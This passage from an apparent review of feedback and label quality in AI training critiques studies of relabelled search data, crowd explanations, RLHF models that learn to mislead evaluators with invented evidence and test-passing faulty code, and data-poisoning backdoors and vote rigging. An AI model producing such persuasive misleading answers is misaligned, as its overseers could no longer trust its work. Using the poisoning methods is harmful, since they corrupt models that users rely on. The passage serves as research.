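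They then trained a three-billion-parameter reranker on each version of the labels and tested each one on 16 datasets from BEIR, a collection of search tests. They scored the rerankers by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results.

| Training labels | All 16 datasets | Seven datasets from sources not used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
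| Original | 0.575 | 0.479 |
| Relabelled by GPT-4o-mini | 0.580 | 0.489 |
| Relabelled by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 0.583 | 0.497 |

The average improvement is small, and it varies by dataset. With both models' labels, the reranker did better on ten datasets and worse on six. Its score on Robust04, a dataset of news articles, rose from 0.531 to 0.589, which accounts for over 40% of the total gain. Chance may also explain some of the changes, since the reranker's score on ArguAna went from 0.740 to 0.730 and then to 0.763 even though the researchers left that task's training labels unchanged. They reported significance tests for their retrievers but not for the reranker.

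The real benefit could be larger than these averages suggest. Robust04, TREC-COVID and TREC-NEWS, three of the datasets with clear gains, come from TREC, a series of search evaluations whose assessors traditionally judge many documents for each of a few questions. A reranker that finds a good but unusual passage is more likely to get credit there than on a test with one labelled passage per question. However, all three datasets also come from unseen sources, so we can't tell from these results whether the clear gains are due to the more extensive judging or to the unseen sources.

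Thakur and colleagues suggest that missing labels affect rerankers less than retrievers, but their results hardly support this. The reranker's gain was between those of the two retrievers they tested, both on all 16 datasets (0.008, compared with 0.007 and 0.014) and on the seven unseen ones (0.018, compared with 0.020 and 0.013).

For the retrievers, the researchers also compared relabelling the affected hard negatives with simply removing them. Removal changed the BEIR average from 0.508 to 0.511 for one retriever and from 0.504 to 0.502 for the other, while relabelling raised it to 0.515 and 0.518. Removing a good passage only stops training from treating it as bad, while relabelling it also gives the model another example of a good answer, which may use quite different words from the first.

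Another experiment supports the argument that missing labels leave much of the correct order intact. The researchers trained a retriever to reproduce an existing reranker's scores instead of using the labels. It scored 0.514 on BEIR, almost the same as with relabelling, and 0.401 on a second benchmark, compared with 0.386 for relabelling. The researchers suspect that existing rerankers were trained on data with the same gaps. If so, this reranker's scores were still good enough to train an effective retriever.

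Rerankers were less successful at finding the missing labels themselves. The researchers used six rerankers to sort each question's hard negatives and checked how many of the passages that GPT-4o had relabelled ranked at the top. The best reranker found 64% of them in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and the best on a set of financial questions found 53%. This could be because the rerankers learned from incomplete labels or because GPT-4o made mistakes.

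GPT-4o's relabelling fills in missing labels but also adds some wrong ones. Three human assessors judged 670 hard negatives without seeing the model's decisions. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.39, and with GPT-4o-mini it was 0.32. For a question asking whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o accepted a passage about a different magazine, *Food & Wine*.

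### Wrong labels in search data

Thakur and colleagues did not check passages that human assessors had marked as relevant. They argue that the way these datasets are made inherently leaves some labels missing, whereas an irrelevant passage is labeled relevant only when an assessor makes a mistake, which they expect to be much rarer. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how rare such mistakes are, and they found one while looking for missing labels. For a question about when the world's premier ice hockey league was established, a passage marked as relevant gives 1997, the year one of the league's teams was founded. The correct date, 1917, appears in a passage that the dataset counted as irrelevant, so training on this question teaches the reranker to prefer the wrong date.

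Adding reasons to the labels does not necessarily expose such errors. In *ExaRanker*, Ferraretto, Laitz and colleagues (2023) trained a reranker on MS MARCO labels together with explanations written by a version of GPT-3.5. With 5,000 relevant passages in the training data, the explanations raised average nDCG@10 on six test datasets from 0.438 to 0.464. With 15,000, the gain was only 0.008. On another test, the reranker scored 0.680 when it gave its label before its explanation, but 0.584 in the reverse order. The FeedbackQA reranker also did slightly worse when it wrote an explanation before predicting the rating.

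The explanations in *ExaRanker* contain more information than the label alone, but they are not an independent check on it, because GPT-3.5 received the label along with the question and passage. Including the label improved the explanations. Given the hockey question and the passage with the wrong date, GPT-3.5 would probably have explained why the passage was relevant.

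## Explanation generators trained on crowd judgements

Crowdworkers can help a developer build an explanation generator by writing explanations for the model to imitate or by judging explanations a model has written. The model may reproduce a careless explanation in its own text, whereas careless judgements affect which texts the developer selects or rewards.

### Explanations written by workers

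Crowdworkers wrote most of the early datasets of free-text explanations. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) used three of them in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. CoS-E and ECQA explain the answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. e-SNLI explains the answers to SNLI, a task in which the reader decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

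CoS-E has well-known faults. For a question about what applying for a job results in, the worker explained the correct answer, "being employed", with "being employed applying for job". For a question about what a cat can do instead of talking, the explanation of "meow" is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", which is true but irrelevant.

To test whether the language model GPT-3 imitates example explanations, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave it 8 to 24 questions with correct answers and explanations, then had it write the explanation for a new question and answer. When the examples came from CoS-E, GPT-3 reproduced known faults of the dataset, including the recurring misspelled phrase "rivers flow trough valleys".

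The researchers then wrote their own explanations for the 115 questions that supplied the prompt examples. On 250 test questions, workers preferred the resulting GPT-3 explanations to those based on CoS-E examples in 79.6% of judgements and had the opposite preference in 6.9%. For e-SNLI the difference was much smaller, at 42.4% against 30.8%. The experiments show that GPT-3 imitated the quality of its examples as well as their format, but they changed only the prompt, so they don't measure how a model trained on thousands of faulty explanations would behave.

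The next table shows how often workers preferred GPT-3's explanation to the one in the dataset, with the opposite preference in brackets. The remaining judgements were ties. The last column shows the results with a filter trained on workers' judgements.

| Dataset | GPT-3 with workers' examples | GPT-3 with researchers' examples | Researchers' examples and filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 44.8% (20.3%) | 78.9% (7.2%) | 93.5% (2.9%) |
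| ECQA | 34.4% (52.7%) | 45.7% (44.5%) | 70.1% (19.9%) |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% (63.6%) | 40.7% (49.6%) | 43.2% (49.9%) |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ECQA, whose explanations also give reasons against the wrong options. Workers couldn't see those options, so the extra reasons may have looked superfluous. Workers preferred GPT-3's explanations overall, but they hardly agreed on which questions it had explained better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05 for the filtered ECQA comparison).

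### Explanations judged by workers

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained the filter on explanations written by GPT-3 rather than by crowdworkers. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question, one by always choosing the most probable next word and four by choosing words partly at random. Three workers marked each explanation as acceptable or not. The researchers used 4,500 of the explanations from each dataset to train T0-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to predict whether an explanation was acceptable. For each new question, the trained filter scored all five candidates and selected the highest-scoring one, as a reranker does with answers.

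The researchers counted a selection as a success only if all three workers had accepted the explanation. They compared training on the majority label of the three workers with training on one of their three labels chosen at random.

| Method of choosing one of five explanations | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Highest probability according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
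| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Full filter, one label per explanation | 57.4% | 38.5% |
| Full filter, majority of three labels | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

With majority labels, the filter beat GPT-3's own probabilities by 7.9 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and 6.7 on SNLI. It also did better when a separate group judged the SNLI test explanations, with a success rate of 35.0% compared with 31.6% for GPT-3's probabilities, so it had not simply learned the preferences of particular workers. The success rate for the best possible choice also fell, to 46.4%, so the new group was probably a little stricter.

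### Three labels or one?

Tripling the labels raised the filter's score by 2.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.2 on SNLI. Over five training runs per filter, the standard errors on CommonsenseQA were 1.1 points for majority labels and 2.8 for single labels, so chance could explain the 2.5-point gain. A smaller model, T5-Large, scored 55.4% with either scheme. With the second group of SNLI workers, single labels did slightly better, at 36.2%. Results usually varied less between training runs with majority labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the gains may not justify collecting three times as many labels.

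The workers' votes help explain why the gain was so small. Workers split two to one on 2,272 of the 4,500 CommonsenseQA training explanations. In those cases, a randomly chosen label contradicts the majority a third of the time, so single labels differ from majority labels on about 17% of all explanations. The same calculation gives 11% for SNLI.

Even if the majority is always right, error rates of 17% and 11% raise the number of training items needed by factors of only about 2.3 and 1.6, according to the rough rule 1 / (1 − 2e)². With single labels, the same budget covers three times as many items. GPT-3 can write new explanations cheaply, so labeling more items once would probably have been better. The researchers didn't test this; both filters were trained on the same 4,500 explanations. Workers earned $0.20 for judging five explanations, so the single labels cost about $180 per dataset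 and the triple labels about $540, before platform fees.

The single-label filter benefited from votes that it never used for training, so a client who hired one worker per item from the start might not have matched it. Wiegreffe and colleagues accepted only workers who had passed an exam and had more than 5,000 approved tasks. They also removed workers who finished implausibly fast or whose absence substantially raised Krippendorff's alpha, and they had others redo the work. The alpha test requires several workers to judge the same items, and it can exclude careful workers with unusual standards. Majority labels might bring a larger gain with an unscreened crowd.

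### What made an explanation acceptable

One version of the filter received only the explanation, without the question or answer, so it couldn't check whether the explanation fit them. It still achieved 57% of the full filter's improvement over random selection on CommonsenseQA, and about two thirds on SNLI. Much of what workers accepted was therefore predictable from the explanation alone, for example from its grammar or obvious falsehoods.

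This doesn't prove that the workers were superficial, because some of GPT-3's random word choices produce garbled sentences, which are bad explanations whatever the question. But workers' other ratings also suggest that form mattered. When they graded explanations on several qualities, acceptability correlated at 0.31 with correct grammar, 0.22 with support for the answer, 0.17 with factual accuracy and only 0.05 with new information. These correlations combine GPT-3's explanations with those from the three datasets. CoS-E, which workers found ungrammatical and unacceptable, probably accounts for part of the link with grammar.

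The full filter learned more than a preference for tidy sentences. On 156 of the 250 CommonsenseQA test questions, it rejected the explanation that GPT-3 had built from the most probable words. Workers rated these two sets of explanations on scales from −1 to 1:

| Quality | Most probable words | Filter's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New information | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Support for the answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |
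| Grammar | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Acceptability | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Acceptability rose, but factual accuracy fell slightly, though the factual ratings did not fall on SNLI. An explanation that adds information also makes more claims that can be false, and the filter's training labels recorded only whether workers accepted the whole text. A developer who looked only at acceptability would have missed the drop in accuracy.

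The experiment also gave GPT-3 only correct answers to explain, and workers compared the explanations under instructions to assume that the answer was correct. This made it easier to judge the explanation by itself, but the labels therefore contain no examples of workers rejecting a fluent defence of a wrong answer.

GPT-3 answered 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly by itself. Workers found its explanations of the correct answers about equally acceptable whether or not GPT-3 would have chosen those answers. A good explanation therefore did not indicate that GPT-3 could have answered the question correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues advise against using such explanations in real applications for this reason.

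### Ranking instead of accepting

A yes-or-no label treats a barely acceptable explanation the same as an excellent one. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, trained scorers on five grades of explanation instead: gold, good, fair, poor and nonsense. They compared several losses, including these three:

- Regression penalises the squared difference between a predicted score and the recorded grade.
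- RankNet, a pairwise loss, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to every pair of explanations with different grades.
- ListNet, a listwise loss, converts all the grades for one question into shares and trains the scorer to reproduce them. The share of explanation i is exp(grade of i) divided by the sum of exp(grade) over the whole list.

A pairwise loss could plausibly work better with real workers, because it ignores how far apart their grades are. Suppose one worker grades three explanations 5, 4 and 3, and another grades them 5, 2 and 1. RankNet gets the same three preferences from both workers. ListNet would learn shares of 67%, 24% and 9% from the first worker and 94%, 5% and 2% from the second, although they agree on the order.

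Bailleux and colleagues claim in their abstract that pairwise methods are more robust to noisy natural annotations, but their results don't support this. ListNet had higher nDCG scores for the top five explanations than RankNet on all four datasets for which they report detailed results.

| Dataset | Regression | RankNet | ListNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| Delta-NLI | 0.795 | 0.862 | 0.918 |
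| WinoWhy | 0.768 | 0.834 | 0.897 |
| MultiNLI | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.889 |

These datasets also don't test natural noise well. People wrote the gold explanations, but the researchers generated the other four grades from templates. One "nonsense" explanation is about the quantum mechanics of penguin migration. A program drew each explanation's score at random from a range for its grade, with some overlap between neighbouring grades, then adjusted it for features such as length and keywords. The overlap adds some noise, and ListNet still performed better. Testing the claim about pairwise losses would require workers' own grades for explanations with realistic faults.

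The researchers' main argument for ranking losses is that regression gives good and bad explanations similar scores. In one example, regression gave the gold explanation 0.51 and the nonsense one 0.48, while ListNet gave them 0.91 and 0.13. A policy trained on the regression scores did not converge, presumably because the reward hardly distinguished good text from bad.

But squared error doesn't inherently squeeze scores together, because it is lowest when the scorer predicts the average score for each kind of explanation. Before the small adjustments, those averages were 0.85 for gold explanations and 0.15 for nonsense, so a well-trained regression model should have separated them by about 0.7. The regression scorers in this study had learned very little, and they also ordered only 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 76% for RankNet and 87% for ListNet. Multiplying the regression scores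 by a constant would widen the gaps but wouldn't correct the order.

### Do explanations help people judge an answer?

A high rating for an explanation doesn't show that it helps anyone. Li and colleagues tested whether explanations help more directly with FeedbackQA, the dataset of rated answers about Covid-19. They trained a model to imitate the comments that workers had written with their ratings. It wrote, for instance, that an answer about wearing gloves in public "is excellent because it unequivocally states that gloves are not recommended".

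New workers then judged 60 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Four separate groups saw the answers with different kinds of help, and two workers in each group judged every answer. The researchers had screened out anyone who failed to recognise randomly chosen passages as bad answers.

| Help shown with the answer | Accuracy | Agreement between workers (correlation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
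| None | 69.17% | 0.31 |
| Summary of the answer | 74.17% | 0.30 |
| Generated explanation | 81.67% | 0.71 |
| Explanation written by a worker | 88.33% | 0.80 |

The generated explanations raised accuracy by 12.5 points, or 15 more correct judgements out of 120. This suggests a real effect, but 120 judgements is too small a sample to measure it precisely. Human explanations beat generated ones by eight judgements, which could be chance. Summaries helped less, so the benefit probably didn't come only from having extra text to read.

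However, accuracy here means agreement with the original FeedbackQA ratings. The workers who gave those ratings also wrote the human explanations, which often state the verdict outright, so a reader who sees "This information does not answer the question" can reproduce the original rating without checking the passage. The generator had learned from the same kind of comments. If the original worker was wrong and an explanation repeated the mistake, a new worker who believed the explanation would count as accurate.

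Li and colleagues warn that agreement can rise when an explanation misleads everyone in the same way. Suppose two workers independently judge whether an answer is right, each with a 70% chance of being correct. They agree 58% of the time. If a persuasive explanation leads 90% of workers to the wrong verdict, two workers agree 82% of the time, but each is correct only 10% of the time. Someone who measured quality by agreement would conclude that the explanation had helped.

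### Training for approval

The danger grows when approval becomes the training signal. If workers can't reliably tell right from wrong, a model can win more approval without becoming more accurate:

approval rate = share of right answers × approval of right answers + share of wrong answers × approval of wrong answers

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and workers approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If the share of right answers rises to 75%, the approval rate rises to 70%. The approval rate also rises to 70% if accuracy stays the same but the model writes better arguments for its wrong answers, so that workers approve 60% of them. A reward model that predicts approval rewards both changes equally.

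Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

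In the other task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

People then judged the models' work from before and after training. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers to story questions, and ten students with programming experience to judge the code. The readers had three minutes per answer and access to the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

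| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

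The models' correctness barely changed. With the first reward, the readers' judgements became worse than coin flips, which would be wrong half the time.

Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. Screening out spammers would have made little difference. Gold questions would have helped only if they included wrong answers with equally convincing arguments.

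The trained model's arguments were better constructed. Before training, an argument might start in favor of one answer and end in favor of the other, which readers easily noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their errors of cause and effect were subtler. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. One argument included detailed, invented statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

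In the programming task, the trained model wrote more complicated code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on tests. One of the trained model's incorrect programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, led to the misleading arguments.

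### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that errors in the training setup caused much of the effect. They found that the code for the story task cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to about 480. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check whether the argument was true.

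The policy could therefore gain little by trying to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues replicated the original experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, either A or B depending on the run. They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model enough of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

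*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply in which the original researchers stand by their conclusion. They point out that popular training software often shortens texts. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The second argument is only partly convincing. Workers who judge long answers in a few minutes often can't check them, and a reward model trained on their labels has the same problem. But the readers in this experiment had the story for three minutes, so they had information that the reward model meant to imitate them lacked. The story experiments therefore show what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model can find the right answer, but they are weak evidence about systems in which both can.

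The programming result is less affected. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

They also did not repeat the human evaluation. Their corrected model still got 28% of the story questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often readers would approve its arguments for those answers. A model can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more persuasive, so the rise in accuracy alone doesn't show whether training for approval made its mistakes harder to detect.

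## Malicious feedback in experiments and in live systems

The evaluators of the persuasive explanations tried to judge correctly, whereas a malicious rater wants the wrong answer to win. A few malicious raters can do more harm than many careless ones because their labels all skew the results in the same direction.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 labels on preference pairs, 500 of them about a particular medicine, and careful raters choose the better answer 90% of the time. If spammers supply 20,000 of the labels, chosen at random and spread over all topics, the better answer's share of the votes falls from 90% to 82%, so it still has a majority on every topic. If malicious raters instead supply 400 labels, all about the medicine and all for the worse answer, the better answer gets only 90 votes from the other 100 labels on the topic, or 18% of the 500. The scorer then learns the wrong order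 for this topic, although only 0.4% of all labels are malicious.

If 20 malicious raters each give 20 false labels and 980 honest ones, their records look normal, so neither accuracy weights nor gold questions on other topics will detect them.

Twenty malicious raters could supply 400 of the 500 labels on the medicine only if they could choose what to rate. With random assignment, they would supply 20% of the labels on every topic, or about 100 on the medicine, and the better answer would keep 72% of the vote. Random assignment can't provide this protection when raters write their own prompts, as users of a public chatbot do.

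### Corrupting a reward model and its policy

The crowdworkers who rated answers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset also wrote the prompts. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used this dataset to simulate a malicious crowdworker. In a small share of the pairs, the study added a secret marker to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer counted as preferred. This was meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the marker. The table shows how often reward models trained on this data gave the less harmful answer the higher score.

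| Share of pairs corrupted | 7B model, ordinary prompts | 7B model, marked prompts | 13B model, ordinary prompts | 13B model, marked prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 212 corrupted pairs, or 0.5% of the data, both reward models usually preferred the more harmful answer to a marked prompt. Their accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed, so a developer who tested only those would not have noticed the problem.

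The policy was harder to corrupt than the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr trained policies against the 7B reward models, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the pairs were corrupted, ten times the share that had misled the reward model. Corrupting 3% was enough if training went over the prompts twice or if the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic, but the single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

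One likely reason is that the attacker has less control over the second stage. The policy can't be rewarded for a harmful answer until it happens to write one. Suppose the untrained policy gives a harmful answer to one marked prompt in 1,000. A single pass through 212 marked prompts will probably produce no harmful answers, while a pass through 2,100 will produce about two. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates some false labels because it already has to work despite frequent disagreement between raters.

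If a developer used the corrupted reward model as a reranker to choose between candidate answers, its scores would determine what users see without a second stage, so the 0.5% figure is more relevant here.

Rando and Tramèr assumed in their experiment that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and doesn't check the labels. They mention a simple safeguard, having one worker write the prompt and another rank the answers. They did not test it, but it would stop a lone attacker from ranking the answers to their own prompts.

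### Training directly on corrupted pairs

Developers who use DPO skip the reward-model stage that made the attack harder. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 language models trained this way. In one set of tests, they swapped the labels on 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, again with a marker in the prompt. On marked prompts, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, truthfulness by 2 to 20, and honesty by at most 12.

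In another set of tests, the researchers rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of HH-RLHF pairs to mention a particular company, politician or political issue. The trained models then mentioned that target more often in reply to marked prompts, by an average of less than one percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. A rater who only chooses between finished answers could not carry out this attack, but a dishonest data supplier could.

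Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, mentions rose by an average of 8 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Estimates by Fu and colleagues suggest that the smallest amounts of corrupted data often do little, although they conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. For Llama-3-8B and one company name, they estimate from a fitted curve that the name appears in 0.06% of replies without corruption, 0.25% when 1% of the pairs are corrupted, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. With the untargeted noise that Gao and colleagues tested, the steep change began only at around 40%.

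Changing the training method helped only a little. In a test on Llama-2-7B, swapped labels lowered the targeted scores by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with robust DPO, which can't restore the right order where most labels are wrong. The drop was 22.7 points with IPO, a related method that limits overfitting, but the attack then changed behaviour on unmarked prompts by 11.6 points, compared with 6.5 for DPO.

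Standard tests may not reveal malicious feedback. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained on HH-RLHF with 10% corrupted pairs learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, yet their scores on the ordinary benchmark still improved. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) proves an upper limit on the harm that attackers can do when they adapt during training, and tests the method on HelpSteer ratings. The scorer in that test is a simple linear model on top of BERT, so the method may not carry over to large reward models.

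### False approval from ordinary users

Chatbot users can't edit answers or change stored labels, as the attackers in these experiments could, but they can write prompts and vote on the replies. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether this is enough to teach a model something false. They wrote prompts that sometimes led a model to state a falsehood, and approved the reply when it did. They mixed these votes with ordinary feedback from UltraFeedback and trained the model with KTO, which learns from approval or disapproval of single replies instead of comparisons between pairs.

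One test used malicious feedback to teach a model that an invented animal exists. With 200 malicious examples among 2,000, the model chose the false statement over the true one in 51% to 65% of cases, up from 5%. In another test, which used false financial headlines, 100 malicious examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones raised that rate from 34% to 73%. General knowledge scores stayed about the same.

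Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. They reason that the malicious votes all support the same claim, such as a false headline, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things, like cooking, and so doesn't oppose it.

Rando and Tramèr drew the opposite conclusion, that the share matters more, because two passes over data with 3% corrupted pairs produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%. The second pass repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones, so the comparison is not a clean test. The honest labels in the two studies also differed, which could explain both results. All those in Rando and Tramèr's data rewarded harmless answers, so they worked against the attack, whereas the honest feedback in the other study had little to do with the false claims. The number of false labels relative to honest ones on the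 same subject probably matters most.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. With up to 2,000 malicious examples among 5,000, it still gave its original answers about the invented animal and the headlines. With 5,000 among 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of answers. Insecure programming was an exception, since 200 malicious examples were enough to produce an insecure pattern in 60% of the model's programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to make it contradict what it has already learned.

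The paper also describes the results with DPO as comparable, but the reported effect was only 11% when the model had to choose between two statements and 5% in open-ended answers. The experiments used models with about seven billion parameters and no commercial safeguards, so they are weak evidence that a few hundred votes could change a current chatbot.

### Helpers and trolls

Unlike a laboratory experiment, a live system shows how people really behave, but the developer usually doesn't know what they intended and rarely trains a second model for comparison. Few people are as open about their motives as the contractor who admitted to choosing the worst outputs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a user who praised a chatbot after getting it to ignore its safety rules. This user may just have been pleased, but the praise would affect training in the same way as deliberate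 sabotage.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) first simulated users who wrote messages and labelled them as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled correctly, and half were "trolls" of various kinds. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. The task was to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages despite the false labels.

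Their methods start with the same check. They split the data into parts, train a classifier on all but one part, and use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. A label is suspicious if the classifier disagrees with it. One method removes only suspicious labels. Another also removes everything from users with too many of them. A third gives each label a trust score:

trust = α × f(this label) + (1 − α) × average f of the user's other labels

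Here f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, and α sets how much the label counts compared with the user's record. With α = 0.5, a doubtful label with f = 0.6 gets a score of 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.45 if they average 0.3.

The table shows the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled test messages, where guessing would give 50%. Without trolls, the error rate was 4%.

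| Behaviour of the trolls | No filtering | Suspicious labels removed | Suspicious users and labels removed | All false labels removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Give random labels 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything as safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything as unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Write only subtly unsafe messages and mark them as safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

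Looking at users as well as labels helped against most trolls. Against those who reversed 80% of their labels, it removed most of the avoidable error, even though 40% of all labels were wrong. But only 54% of the labels it removed were false, so it also discarded a lot of good data. The trust score left an error rate of 15% with these trolls, but did no harm when there were none.

Every method based on removing labels raised the error rate when trolls wrote only subtly unsafe messages and marked them as safe. The data contained no similar messages with correct labels to counteract the trolls' labels. That can't fully explain the increase, because a method that removed only whole users discarded 63% of these trolls' messages and none from helpers, yet the error rate still rose from 21% to 38%.

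The simulated trolls lied often enough to have bad records, but a trust score can protect someone who lies only rarely. If the classifier gives a false label a probability of 0.1 and the user's other labels average 0.9, that good record raises the false label's score from 0.1 to 0.5.

Ju and colleagues then studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages in a sample to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, a method that considered the user's other messages identified poor ones more accurately than one that looked at each message alone. But these users had not labelled anything, so the test shows only that people who write one bad message tend to write others. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot on the filtered data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

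### Vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It then uses these votes to rank the models by Bradley-Terry score. A high rank is good publicity, which gives people a reason to cheat. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr et al., 2025) estimates that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking without defences such as bot protection.

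Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give much higher figures for the same approach of recognising a favoured model and voting for it whenever it appears. They estimate that moving up one place takes over 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and over 20,000 for a high-ranked one. These figures include all the comparisons an attacker must go through, whereas the lower figure covers only those with the favoured model. With more than 190 models on the site, any one of them appears in only about 1% of comparisons.

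An attacker can also use the other 99%. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so if the scores of a model's past opponents rise, its wins against them count for more. In simulations with 1.7 million real votes and 129 models, 20,000 votes chosen this way raised a model by about ten places, compared with four for the simple approach. That is about 2,000 votes per place, whereas the paper's abstract says that "hundreds" can be enough. The lower number probably applies to models whose scores are very close to that of the next model up.

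These figures are for an attacker who always knows which models wrote the answers. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the comparisons, the gain fell to between four and six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending users who keep giving the same response removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. A statistical test for unusual voting patterns also worked at first, but attackers who voted normally about 20% of the time reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of their gain. The third defence discarded votes for any model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. It still left the attacker a gain of six or seven places, and it would also distort honest results. If one model wins 75% of its comparisons with another, the filter would discard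 the 25% it loses, so it would appear to win every time.

Min and colleagues told the site about the problem in September 2024. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers, who already used bot protection, limits on voting rates and detection of malicious users. The developers were also adding reCAPTCHA and logins. Huang and colleagues expect these measures to make an attack substantially more expensive. Both teams ran their attacks offline, so their results don't show whether anyone has manipulated the real leaderboard.

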